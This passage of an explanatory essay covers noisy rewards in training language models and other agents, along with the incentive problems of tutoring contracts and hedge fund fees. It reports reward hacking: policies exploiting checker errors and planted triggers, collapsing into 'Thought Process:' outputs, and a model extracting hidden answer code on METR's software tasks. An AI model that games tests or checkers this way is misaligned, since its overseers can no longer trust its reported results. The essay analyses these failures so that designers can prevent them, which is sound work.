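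Another set used the natural errors of a rule-based checker. The table shows the average percentage of problems each model solved on its first attempt across six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Language model as checker | Rules plus appeals | Appeals plus forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
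| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 25.7 | 39.7 | 32.1 | 40.1 | 42.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction gained 2 to 3 points over the plain rule-based checker. The gain was less consistent when a problem counted as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded. By that looser measure, Llama-3.2-3B did slightly worse with the correction (26.8%) than without it (27.7%).

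It is hard to say why the forward correction helps. It amounts to subtracting 1 − g from every reward, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that subtracting a constant leaves the average update unchanged in the basic theory. So under their noise model, uncorrected rewards already push the policy in the right direction. GRPO's normalisation removes any constant shift or rescaling of the rewards, which would cancel both corrections, so Cai and colleagues bypass it. The improvement might come from bypassing it, or from a different balance between the reward and the penalty that keeps the policy close to where it started. An earlier version of the paper described a different way of applying the corrections, which would have cancelled the backward one. Both versions report 33.7% for the forward correction on the first model, so it is unclear which procedure produced that number.

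### Errors that a policy can trigger

Suppose the policy finds a kind of wrong answer that the checker accepts 90% of the time. Giving that answer earns an average reward of 0.9, twice what the policy earns by trying to solve the problem and being right half the time (p = 0.5), so training favours the wrong answer. Even a policy that was always right would earn only 0.8.

The trick can spread quickly. Suppose 1 answer in 1,000 uses it, too few to have much effect on the f that the designer measured beforehand. If each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of answer by the reward it earns, and honest work stays at p = 0.5, the trick's share doubles relative to honest work in every round. After ten rounds, about half of all answers use the trick. Reaching half would take 59 rounds if honest work were always right, so we should expect exploits to spread faster on hard problems,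 where honest work is wrong more often.

Correcting for the average error rates does not help. After the backward correction, the trick earns (0.9 − 0.1)/0.7 = 1.14 on average, compared with 1 for a right answer. No correction based only on pass or fail can make a right answer earn more than the trick, because the trick passes more often. The designer needs a better checker or another signal that tells the two apart.

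Cai and colleagues derive the same limit in general form. When the checker's error rates vary between kinds of answer, the average update contains an extra term. This term is the covariance between the correction's weight and the direction of the update among answers that are equally right or equally wrong. They report that their corrections still worked when error rates depended on the answer's format, but recommend improving the checker if superficial features predict its verdicts.

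A checker's dependence on format may be harmless. In one example, a checker that expected the fraction 448/15625 rejected the equivalent decimal, 0.028672. A policy trained with that checker might learn to write fractions, which is fine if the reader doesn't mind them.

False positives are more dangerous than false negatives. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Egashira and colleagues, who made a checker for arithmetic problems pass any answer that contained a chosen trigger. When the trigger was the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a clean checker. When the trigger was starting the answer with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because using it offered too little advantage over answering without it. The damage depended on the product of that advantage and how often the policy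 used the trigger before training.

A policy can also find a trigger that nobody planted. In another experiment from the review, a language-model judge tended to accept answers that began like reasoning. After training, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". With a different judge, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers. A checker's error rates can also change as the policy improves. One checker that worked without an answer key caught 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones, so f rose from 0.32 to 0.83.

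Some exploits inflate the recorded reward but do little harm to the policy. In one study, flawed unit tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points, while accuracy on new problems hardly changed.

Current models exploit imperfect checks often enough to distort measurements. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR published no percentage for the cheating, but it estimated the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considers neither figure robust, and it believes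 the wording of prompts and instructions also affects how much a model cheats.

Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 13 frontier models using software tools exploited their grading scripts between 0% and 22.3% of the time, depending on the model. An automated attacker could also find a wrong solution that passed the tests on 28.5% of the tasks that one team sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark. These figures describe models after training, so they do not prove that flawed rewards taught them to cheat.

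### Picking the luckiest score

Even if errors do not depend on behaviour, choosing the highest of many scores favours answers whose errors happen to raise their scores. Suppose a designer generates n equally good answers, scores each with a normally distributed error, and keeps the one with the highest score. The expected error in that score is 0.56 standard deviations for two answers, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand. For large n it grows roughly like √(2 ln n), slowly but without limit.

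If the answers also differ in quality, part of the winner's score reflects its quality rather than noise. The table assumes that quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

| Answers scored | Winner's score, error of 1 | Winner's true quality, error of 1 | Winner's score, error of 3 | Winner's true quality, error of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 4.87 | 0.49 |
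| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 7.93 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 10.25 | 1.02 |

The real part of the score is the fraction that shrinkage would keep, which is one half when the error is 1 and one tenth when it is 3. Selection still finds better answers in every row, so the main danger is that the designer treats the whole score as real.

Selecting the highest-scoring answer does more harm when some answers' scores have larger errors than others. Suppose 50 careful answers have a true value of 1 and 50 sloppy ones have a true value of 0. If the scoring errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for careful answers and 3 for sloppy ones, the best careful score averages 3.25 and the best sloppy score 6.75, so the highest-scoring answer is nearly always a sloppy one.

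If the errors were new each time, scoring the winning answer again would show whether its high score was due to luck. But many designers use a reward model, which is trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer and typically gives the same answer the same score every time. Even if its errors average zero across all answers, a policy can learn to produce the answers it scores too high, and the errors then act like bias.

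### Overoptimisation

Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a policy is optimised against a learned reward model. Having people judge every answer would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model in place of the true outcome. They trained other reward models to imitate the gold model, then optimised against these imitations, either by picking the best of n answers or by reinforcement learning. The policy's score from the imitation kept rising, but its gold score rose at first and then fell.

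For reinforcement learning, they fitted the gold score with the formula

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α and β are constants and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained policy's behaviour has moved from the original. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). The score returns to its starting value at d = e^(α/β), which is 2.7 times as far, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. If the score peaked at a divergence of 10, for instance, all the gains would be gone at about 74.

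The early rise in true quality resembles the effect of picking the best of n answers. That moves the policy by a KL divergence of about ln n − 1 when n is large, and improves the result roughly in proportion to √(ln n). But if the errors were normal, independent and of equal size, true quality would keep rising. The fall therefore suggests that imitation models make larger or more systematic errors on the unusual answers that heavy optimisation finds.

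Later work supports the shape of the curve more clearly than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) studied methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. The formula fitted well, but a quadratic in d did about equally well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for how the size of the preference dataset affects the curve, so a designer cannot use their formula to work out how much data would postpone the peak.

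Work on automatic checkers has since shown that a reward can diverge from the true outcome even without a learned reward model. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a fixed program checked the answers to logic puzzles. Recorded and true rewards began to diverge after about 250 training steps, and by step 500 they differed by 3.5 points out of 10.

### Errors with heavy tails

Designers often limit overoptimisation by subtracting from the reward a penalty proportional to the policy's KL divergence from the original model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether this works depends on how common extreme errors in the reward are. If the error is light-tailed, meaning that errors become rare very quickly as their size increases, loosening the penalty lets the best policy reach an arbitrarily high true reward. If the error is heavy-tailed, some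 policies earn an arbitrarily high recorded reward but no more true reward than the original model.

When reward errors have a heavy tail, a policy can gain a lot of reward from extreme errors while changing little on average. Suppose the original policy produces an answer overrated by at least x points with probability 1/x². A new policy gives such answers 1% of the time, in the same relative proportions as before, and otherwise behaves like the original. With this tail, answers overrated by at least x points are overrated by 2x on average. With x = 1,000, the new policy gains about 20 points of average reward for a KL divergence of about 0.08. With x = 1,000,000, it gains about 20,000 points, a thousand times as much, for a divergence of 0.22, less than three times as much. If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, gaining 20 points in this way would take a divergence of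 about 20,000, and almost any penalty on divergence would prevent it.

Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error, so their theorem does not explain the overoptimisation seen with those models. It is more relevant to rewards taken from real-world quantities, which often have heavy tails. A reward with a fixed range, such as pass or fail, cannot have this problem.

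*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing the KL divergence with the related Rényi divergence, which limits how much weight a policy can shift towards extremely high scores. The average recorded reward then stays bounded for a fixed divergence. The proof covers tails that thin out faster than any power of x, so it would not apply to the 1/x² tail in the example.

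## Should losses be subtracted from earlier gains?

Anyone who measures the same thing repeatedly and pays for improvement has to decide what to do when the measure falls. Suppose a school district tests a pupil every month and pays a tutoring firm $10 for each point gained since the last test. If the pupil has a bad day in March, a normal score in April will look like progress. The district can ignore the fall in March or subtract it from the firm's pay. It can also use a high-water mark, a rule that pays only when the measure exceeds its highest earlier value. Many hedge funds use this rule to calculate managers' fees.

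The table applies the three rules to a pupil who learns nothing and scores 50, 56, 48, 58 and 50 on five tests.

| Score | Change | Pay every rise, ignore falls | High-water mark | Full netting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | | | | |
| 56 | +6 | $60 | $60 | $60 |
| 48 | −8 | $0 | $0 | −$80 |
| 58 | +10 | $100 | $20 | $100 |
| 50 | −8 | $0 | $0 | −$80 |
| Total | 0 | $160 | $80 | $0 |

### How much each rule pays for noise

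Suppose the district tests a pupil 12 times while the firm achieves nothing. Each score equals the pupil's unchanging true level plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s. The 12 scores give 11 changes from one test to the next.

If the district pays for every rise, what matters is the average size of a rise, counting falls as zero. Each change is the difference between two independent errors, so its standard deviation is √2 × s. For a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the average of the positive part is σ/√(2π). The average payment per step is therefore

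√2 × s/√(2π) = s/√π ≈ 0.56s,

and over 11 steps the firm collects about 6.2s. Neighbouring changes share a score and so are correlated, but this does not affect the average of their sum.

With a high-water mark, the payments add up to the highest score minus the first. The first score's error averages zero, and the largest of 12 normal errors averages 1.63s, so the firm collects about 1.6s.

With full netting, the payments are

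(M₂ − M₁) + (M₃ − M₂) + … + (M₁₂ − M₁₁) = M₁₂ − M₁.

Every score except the first and last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out. The first and last scores have the same average, so the firm collects zero on average.

If s is 6 points, a firm that teaches nothing earns an average of $372 when the district pays for every rise, $98 with a high-water mark and nothing with full netting. More frequent testing widens the gap. With 100 scores, the totals are about 56s, 2.5s and zero. More tests help a district that averages the scores, but they cost it money if it pays for every rise.

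Paying for every rise also distinguishes poorly between good and bad firms. A firm whose pupil truly gains s points between tests earns about 1.20s per step, only about twice the 0.56s a useless firm earns.

Under the high-water mark, if a lucky score is 10 points too high, the firm earns nothing for the pupil's next 10 points of real progress.

### Agents that lose ground on purpose

If losses are not subtracted, an agent that can both lower and raise the measure can earn reward repeatedly without relying on luck. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) set out to train a system to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) recount in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* that the agent earned reward for moving towards the goal, but rode in small circles and never got there.

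Suppose a bicycle earns one point for each metre it moves toward a distant goal and loses nothing for moving away. If it rides in a circle 20 metres across, each lap brings it 20 metres closer and then takes it 20 metres back, so it earns 20 points per lap. Riding straight to a goal 100 metres away earns 100 points once, which the circling bicycle matches after five laps.

Forbes and colleagues mention a football-playing robot that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate. They also describe an agent that received a bonus for visiting places where it could not predict what would happen next. It ended up watching a screen of flashing random images, which kept earning it the bonus.

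A reward function can be exploited even if only one of its terms fails to subtract losses from earlier gains. In *OVRL-v2*, Yadav, Majumdar and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to find where in an unfamiliar building a given photograph had been taken. They started with a reward function from earlier research that rewarded the agent for approaching the goal and penalized it equally for moving away. It also rewarded the agent for turning to face the goal, but only within a certain radius, so turning away outside the radius carried no penalty. The agent learned to enter the radius, turn towards the goal, leave, turn away and enter again, without ever ending the episode. Yadav and colleagues suspect that the earlier researchers missed the exploit because it appears only in larger experiments.

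They fixed it by treating the agent as facing 180 degrees away from the goal whenever it was outside the radius, and by rewarding every decrease in that angle and penalizing every increase. An agent that enters at 90 degrees to the goal gains 90 degrees' worth of reward, and another 90 by turning to face the goal. If it leaves, it loses all 180. With this rule, a score that combines success with the directness of the route rose from 27.9 to 33.5. The success rate hardly changed (60.6% before and 59.9% after), so the improvement came from shorter routes.

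Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, warns of a related pattern in agents that complete web forms. If filling in a field earns a reward by itself, the agent fills in fields repeatedly and never submits the form. Verma describes this as a general danger and does not report a particular training run.

Subtracting losses would stop the agent from collecting a reward twice for the same field, but it would not make the agent submit the form, because a completed form keeps its points even if it is never sent. Verma suggests rewarding some steps only if the whole task succeeds. Early in training, however, every attempt may fail, and the agent would then learn nothing from those rewards. Verma therefore recommends rewarding valid commands, safe behaviour and verified progress (such as correct values in the fields) even in failed attempts, and rewarding extras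 such as efficiency only when the task succeeds.

*ELLA* (2021), a method for training agents to follow instructions, gives the agent the bonus for a given subtask only once per episode and subtracts all its bonuses at the end of a successful run. A successful run therefore earns exactly what it would have earned without the bonuses.

### Potential-based shaping

Researchers use "shaping", which means adding rewards for intermediate progress, to speed up learning when the real reward comes rarely or late. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows how to add such rewards without changing which policy is best.

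The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), known as a potential function, which says how promising that state is. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes a reward one step later worth γ times as much now. Over N steps, the discounted extra rewards cancel in the same way as the monthly payments did:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

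If the task never ends, the final term shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the scores are bounded. If the task ends, the designer has to set the score of the last state to zero, a condition that Forbes and colleagues credit to Grzes (2017). In both cases the extra rewards add −Φ(s₀) to every policy's total. The agent cannot change the score of the state it starts in, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

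The same reasoning works from any later state s. The best total the agent can still achieve falls by Φ(s) whichever action it takes next, so the best action is the same with and without shaping.

The formula γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) has to include the discount factor γ, or an agent could gain reward by moving back and forth between states. Suppose γ = 0.9 and an agent moves from a state with score Φ = 0 to one with Φ = 1 and back. The formula gives 0.9 for the first move and −1 for the second, which is worth −0.9 after one step of discounting, so the loop yields nothing. With the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the agent would get 1 for the first move and a discounted −0.9 for the second, so each loop would yield 0.1.

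If a completed web form has a score of 0.8 and the episode ends there, the agent keeps the 0.8 without submitting the form. Giving the last state a score of zero subtracts the 0.8 at the final step, so only the reward for submission remains.

Shaping can still help because it changes when the reward arrives, even though the extra rewards no longer affect the total in any way that depends on the agent's behaviour. An agent that makes a useful move at step 3 gets a positive signal at step 3, instead of having to work out much later which of its moves led to success. Forbes and colleagues cite a proof by Wiewiora (2003) that this kind of shaping is equivalent to starting the learner with well-chosen initial values.

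A district that pays for a pupil's progress should keep the final score in the formula, because it wants to reward the change from first score to last. Setting the final potential to zero is for designers who reward the true outcome separately and use the potential only as a hint along the way.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that any added reward that is not a difference of potentials will make a worse policy look best in some environments, so a designer who knows nothing more about the environment cannot safely use one. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known shaping failures to such rewards. Rescaling all rewards by a positive factor is harmless, as is adding a difference of potentials.

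### Which progress rewards are safe from loops?

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *ViStep-RL*, prove a simple theorem about loops. Suppose a score measures progress between 0 and 1, and a rule pays F(φ, ψ) whenever the score moves from φ to ψ. They call the rule loop-neutral if its undiscounted payments add up to zero over every sequence of scores that ends where it began. The theorem says that a rule is loop-neutral if and only if there is some function h for which

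F(φ, ψ) = h(ψ) − h(φ).

One direction is the cancellation again: the sum over a loop is h of the last score minus h of the first, and these are equal. For the other direction, suppose that every loop pays zero, and define h(x) as F(0, x), the payment for moving from 0 to x. Staying at 0 is a loop, so h(0) = 0. Going from 0 to x and back is also a loop, so the return trip must pay −h(x). Finally, the loop from 0 to φ to ψ and back to 0 gives

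h(φ) + F(φ, ψ) − h(ψ) = 0,

which rearranges into the formula.

The designer can still choose h. With h(x) = x², for example, moving from 0.8 to 1 earns 0.36 while moving from 0 to 0.2 earns only 0.04, which may suit a task whose last steps are the hardest. The theorem covers only rules that depend on the previous and current scores, so it doesn't cover a high-water mark, which also depends on the highest score so far. A high-water mark can reward a loop the first time the score reaches a new peak, but repeating the same loop earns nothing more. If the score can never fall, rewarding every rise is the same as subtracting losses from gains and creates no problem.

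Limiting how much a single step can gain or lose can stop losses and earlier gains from cancelling out, as *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes about its own clipped rewards.

The theorem also rules out rewarding the agent with its current score at every step, which Chen and colleagues call a cumulative reward. Suppose a task lasts ten steps and has five equal parts, the last of which is giving an answer. An agent that completes the first four parts in the first step and then does nothing scores 0.8 at every step, for a total of 8. An agent that completes one part every two steps, finishing at step ten, scores 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and so on up to 1, for a total of 5. Netting gives the idle agent a total of 0.8 and the agent that finishes a total of 1.

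If answering ends the task, the cumulative rule also rewards delay. An agent that has completed four parts at the first step would earn 1.8 by answering at the second step, but 8.2 by waiting until the tenth.

### Netting in recent training experiments

Chen and colleagues tested this difference on models that work through a series of images. In one task, the model reads the text on each image and later has to say which image contained a given word, relying on notes because the images are out of view. A program checks which parts of the task are supported by valid evidence, and the score is essentially the share of parts that pass. If the model spoils a note, it loses the credit for that note and every later part that depended on it.

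They trained several versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, from the same starting point and with the same training budget. The table shows how often each version completed the whole task with valid evidence throughout.

| Reward for progress | 500 test tasks | 200 further tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Change in score (netting) | 25.8% | 15.5% |
| None, only penalties for errors | 23.8% | 12.5% |
| Current score at every step | 22.6% | 12.0% |

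On the larger set, netting beat the cumulative reward by 3.2 percentage points (16 of 500 tasks), with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 5.6 points. This interval accounts for chance differences between test tasks but not between training runs, so another run might give a different gap. The cumulative reward did slightly worse than no progress reward, which would be expected if it taught the model to hold on to partial results, but these completion rates alone cannot confirm that explanation. Measured instead by the average share of parts completed, the version without a progress reward did best on the 500 tasks (54.1%, compared with 51.8% for netting).

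The progress reward had a larger effect on a model with about 7 billion parameters. With the same update method, the model completed 60.0% of 200 tasks when trained on changes in the score and 53.5% when trained only on whether the final answer was right.

*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence because it repeats each training run three times and separates the size of the reward from its timing. Its agents carry out requests in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web applications. One request is to move a wake-up alarm to 06:00 and turn off two other alarms, and three automatic checks determine whether the agent has succeeded. The researchers run these checks after every turn. The reward for each turn is half the change in the share of checks passed, plus 1 if the agent completes the whole request.

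An agent that moves the alarm and turns off only one of the others earns a third of a point in total, while one that only reads the list of alarms earns nothing. If only success were rewarded, both would earn zero, and GRPO, which learns by comparing attempts at the same task, would treat them the same. During training, in 54.9% of the groups where every attempt by the smallest model failed, some attempts still made more progress than others.

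The table shows the average percentage of requests completed. In the middle column, each attempt gets the same total score as in the last column, but the score is split equally among its turns.

| Model and test set | Success only (GRPO) | Progress added, shared equally | Progress credited to the turn that made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, normal | 66.3 | 65.4 | 71.5 |
| 9B, normal | 72.8 | 74.8 | 78.2 |
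| 35B, normal | 75.0 | 76.4 | 78.7 |
| 4B, harder | 46.5 | 47.8 | 53.0 |
| 9B, harder | 60.8 | 62.2 | 63.9 |
| 35B, harder | 66.7 | 65.1 | 68.1 |

Most of ProCredit's improvement came from crediting progress to the right turn, since adding the same reward to the total had no consistent benefit. This fits the theory of shaping, which holds that extra rewards help through their timing. ProCredit's advantage was clearest for the smallest model, whose results on the normal tests varied little between runs. For the largest model, ProCredit scored 78.7 on those tests, barely above the 78.5 of another method that used only success.

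Discounting with γ = 0.95 instead of 1 sharply lowered ProCredit's results on the normal tests, to 68.5, 68.2 and 65.1. At that rate, a turn taken 20 turns before success gets only 36% of the credit for it, so short attempts look better than long ones. The 9-billion-parameter model learned to make its attempts 20% shorter than with plain GRPO, and it failed more of the medium and hard tasks, which need more steps.

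Ma and colleagues do not set the final score to zero, so their agents keep the reward for partial progress. They state that the best policies stay the same if the task is solvable, because a successful attempt earns 1.5 and a failed one always earns less than 0.5. But the ranking of imperfect policies can change. A policy that succeeds 20% of the time and otherwise passes no checks earns 0.30 on average, while one that never succeeds but always passes nine checks out of ten earns 0.45, even though a designer who cares only about complete success would prefer the first policy.

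Some tasks have no checks to run halfway through. For agents that search for the answer to a question, *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen copy of the original model to estimate how predictable the right answer has become from what the agent has found so far. It converts this estimate into a score and rewards the agent for changes in that score. The reward is log 2, or about 0.69, for a search that halves the remaining gap, and zero for a search that adds nothing.

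On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search questions, this raised accuracy from 30.0% with GRPO to 35.6% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 36.4% to 42.6% for a 30-billion-parameter model. The version Tao and colleagues tested also gives each search some credit for progress over the next few turns, because a search may only find the link to a page that the agent opens later. As a result, the rewards no longer cancel exactly. When they extended this credit too far ahead, accuracy fell to 28.9%, below GRPO, though they ran each of these variants only once.

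### What netting cannot remove

When losses are subtracted from gains, the firm's pay still depends on the noise in the first and last scores. In the example of the 12 tests, a firm that teaches nothing earns zero on average, but its pay has a standard deviation of about 1.4s, or $85 for one pupil. The district could reduce the standard deviation to 0.82s by paying for the difference between the average of the last three scores and the average of the first three. A pupil who improves steadily would then get credit for only nine of the 11 months of progress, so the district would have to raise the rate to compensate.

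The firm's average payment stays at zero only if the firm cannot choose when to stop. Suppose it can end the contract after any test from the second onwards, and knows the pupil's true level and the usual size of the errors. It can then wait for a high enough score and leave, earning about 1.3s on average without teaching anything. That is $79 in this example, most of what a high-water mark would have paid. A district that uses netting should therefore fix the date of the last test in advance.

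Every error in the state score also carries over into a netted reward. Chen and colleagues show that if the score is wrong by at most ε at each step, the total reward for progress is wrong by at most 2ε, however long the task lasts. A cumulative reward can be wrong by ε at every step. With ε = 0.1 and 32 steps, the total error is at most 0.2 for the progress reward and 3.2 for the cumulative reward.

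Errors partway through an episode can still mislead a learning system that credits each action separately. If the checking program wrongly marks a subgoal as complete at step 5 and corrects the mistake at step 9, the total reward is right, but training will reinforce the action at step 5 and discourage whatever the agent happened to do at step 9.

Netting stops an agent from being rewarded twice for the same progress, but it does not cancel an error that lasts until the end, so the agent can still be rewarded for progress that wasn't real. Even with full netting, a firm that adds 5 points to the last score by drilling the test's own questions earns an extra $50. In TRACE, a search query that happens to contain the right answer might raise the score even if the search finds no evidence for that answer.

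Subtracting losses also works only if the agent can give back reward it has already earned. A learned policy can receive a negative reward, but a firm whose monthly pay cannot fall below zero keeps everything it earns from each rise. Even if the firm's contract nominally subtracts losses, it pays the same 6.2s for noise as a rule that ignores them.

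## What happens when the agent does not bear its losses?

An agent that shares in gains but bears none of the losses has a reason to prefer erratic results. Much of the evidence comes from hedge funds, lightly regulated investment funds for wealthy people and institutions, because most use nearly the same contract. The manager typically collects 1% to 2% of the fund's assets each year, plus 20% of any profit, and owes nothing if the fund loses money. Most funds also have a high-water mark, which means the manager must recover earlier losses before taking another share of profit.

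### Why a floor rewards risk

Suppose a manager receives 20% of any profit, bears none of the losses, and can choose between two investments. One gains $1 million for certain, and the other is equally likely to gain or lose $10 million. The safe investment earns the manager $200,000. The bet earns the manager $2 million half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of $1 million. The bet breaks even on average before the manager's fee, so investors lose an average of $1 million after it.

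The manager might even take a bet that loses the fund 8 on average. If the bet has a 10% chance of gaining 10 and otherwise loses 10, it pays the manager as much on average as the safe investment does. Larger losses would not change the manager's pay.

A call option is a contract that pays the amount by which an asset's value exceeds a set level, and nothing if it falls short. The manager in effect owns a call option on a fifth of the fund. Options are worth more when results are more uncertain, just as a tutoring firm whose pay has a floor earns more when test scores are more erratic.

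The cost of a floor depends on whether it applies to each result or to the total. For example, a tutoring firm might earn $10 per point of measured gain and teach its 100 pupils nothing. If each pupil's measured gain has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 8.5 points, a separate floor for each pupil gives the firm an average of about $34 per pupil, or $3,400 in all. If the district instead applies the floor to the sum of the gains and losses, the firm collects about $340 on average. Pooling n pupils this way divides the total payment for noise by √n.

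Designers can also unintentionally limit a learned policy's losses. If a right answer earns 1, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, the policy does best by always guessing. If a wrong answer earns −1 instead, guessing has a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right is above one half.

People often have more to lose than the contract takes from them. In the first example, the bet raises the manager's average pay by 0.8. If a loss would also end the manager's job, the safe investment is better for the manager whenever the job is worth more than 1.6, or eight more payments of 0.2. *The Economics of Hedge Funds* (Lan, Wang and Yang, 2013) models a manager who is indifferent to risk but has a profitable strategy to protect. This manager borrows less to invest after poor results, because the strategy earns fees only while the fund survives.

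A risk-averse manager who is paid with an option may make the fund safer, because the option ties the manager's own income to the fund. *Hedge Fund Fee Structure and Risk Exposure* (Braun and Roche, 2017) cites theoretical work by Jennifer Carpenter and by Ross in which paying managers with options does not necessarily make them take more risk. A floor on the manager's pay may even help investors if the manager would otherwise turn down risky investments that are good on average.

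### Copying a skilled record

Investors might hope that a long record would expose a manager without skill. Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, show that it may not. They describe each year's result as a multiple, x, of what a benchmark such as government bonds would have earned, so x = 1.1 means 10% more than the benchmark. An unskilled manager is one whose multiple averages no more than 1, whatever he does. They prove that such a manager can reproduce any record x₁, x₂, …, x_T, with every multiple at least 1, with probability at least

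1/(x₁ · x₂ · … · x_T).

For ten years of 10% excess returns, this is 1/1.1¹⁰, or about 38.6%. For twenty years it is about 15%.

The proof describes how to do this. Suppose the imitator has $100 million and wants to report $110 million. He sells 110 million options, each paying $1 if a stock index is below a chosen level on a certain day. He sets the level so that each option sells for one eleventh of a dollar, and collects $10 million. The fund now holds $110 million, just enough to pay every buyer. It loses all of this if the index is below the level on that day, and keeps all of it otherwise.

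An option that costs one eleventh of a dollar and pays $1 should pay out about one time in eleven. In Foster and Young's model it pays out no more often than that, because the index grows faster on average than safe assets, and standard option pricing leaves out this extra growth. The fund therefore survives each year with probability at least 10/11, or 1/1.1, and multiplying the probabilities over several years gives the formula. The options need to last only a day, so the imitator can hold ordinary bonds for the rest of the year, and he doesn't need to know how the skilled manager earned her returns.

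The second half of the theorem is that, under any contract without penalties, the imitator's expected fee, as a share of the returns he can be expected to deliver, is at least as high as that of the manager he copies. In Foster and Young's example, bonds yield 5% and a $100 million fund pays its manager 2% of assets and 20% of profit. A skilled manager who beats bonds by 10% every year takes about 4.4% of the fund annually, or over $80 million in ten years. An imitator who adds no value makes over $40 million on average in the same period.

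A high-water mark does not stop him, because his fund reaches a new high every year until it collapses. Postponing the bonus to the end of the tenth year does not stop him either. He then has a 61% chance of receiving no bonus, but if the fund survives, it will have grown to $352 million. His bonus averages $43.3 million, or about $26 million after discounting at 5%, and he collects the annual 2% while he waits. A longer wait makes the fund less likely to survive but larger if it does, and the two effects cancel out.

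The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* version, *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (2010), extends the conclusion to clawbacks. A full clawback works much like postponement here, because an imitator whose fund collapses returns his bonuses and is left roughly where he would have been without them.

Penalties might seem certain to work, since they remove the floor. But a penalty is only as good as the manager's ability to pay it, so Foster and Young assume that the manager deposits an amount δ in advance and loses it if the fund collapses. Write X for the product of the multiples and φ for the manager's total fee. A skilled manager could have turned the deposit into δX by investing it herself, so she will run the fund only if

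φ > δ(X − 1).

The imitator earns the fee with probability 1/X and otherwise loses the deposit, so he will run a fund if

φ/X > δ(1 − 1/X).

Multiplying both sides of the imitator's condition by X gives the skilled manager's condition. With a $10 million deposit and ten years of 10% excess returns, both need a fee above $15.9 million. Any deposit that keeps out a risk-neutral imitator therefore also keeps out the skilled manager.

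This result is less worrying outside finance. It assumes that a skilled manager gives up large returns by leaving money on deposit, but a good tutor's skill doesn't raise the return on her savings. A deposit therefore costs her little if she expects her pupils to do well, but it is expensive for a firm that expects to fail. A tutoring firm also has no market where it can bet any amount on its pupils' scores at fair odds. It can make scores more erratic, but it would struggle to produce ten good years in a row that way.

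In finance, the result depends on investors seeing only the fund's returns, and the calculations of the imitator's earnings assume he cares only about the average amount he earns. A cautious manager, or one who wants a lasting reputation, might not try it. Foster and Young reply that a cautious imitator can spread his risk by opening several funds under separate names, each making an independent bet. With 20 funds, an average of about 8 would survive ten years, and the chance of all 20 collapsing is less than 1 in 10,000.

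The theorem does not show how many managers do this. Foster and Young cite a 2004 study by Agarwal and Naik, who found that many stock-focused hedge funds have payoffs like those of selling insurance against a market fall. Foster and Young acknowledge that this does not prove the managers are deliberately faking skill. Some may sincerely believe they can beat the market, but their investors face the same losses either way.

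### How a 19% fee became 50%

Investors can pay for profits they never keep even if no manager is faking. Ben-David, Birru and Rossi (2021), in *The Performance of Hedge Fund Performance Fees*, studied 5,917 funds from 1995 to 2016. The average performance fee in the funds' contracts, weighted by assets, was 19.0% of profit. But investors as a group paid $113.3 billion in performance fees, or 49.6% of the funds' combined profit of $228.2 billion. A 19% fee on that combined profit would have been $43.3 billion. Profit here is measured after subtracting the annual management fee and, for most funds, a return equal to a short-term interest rate.

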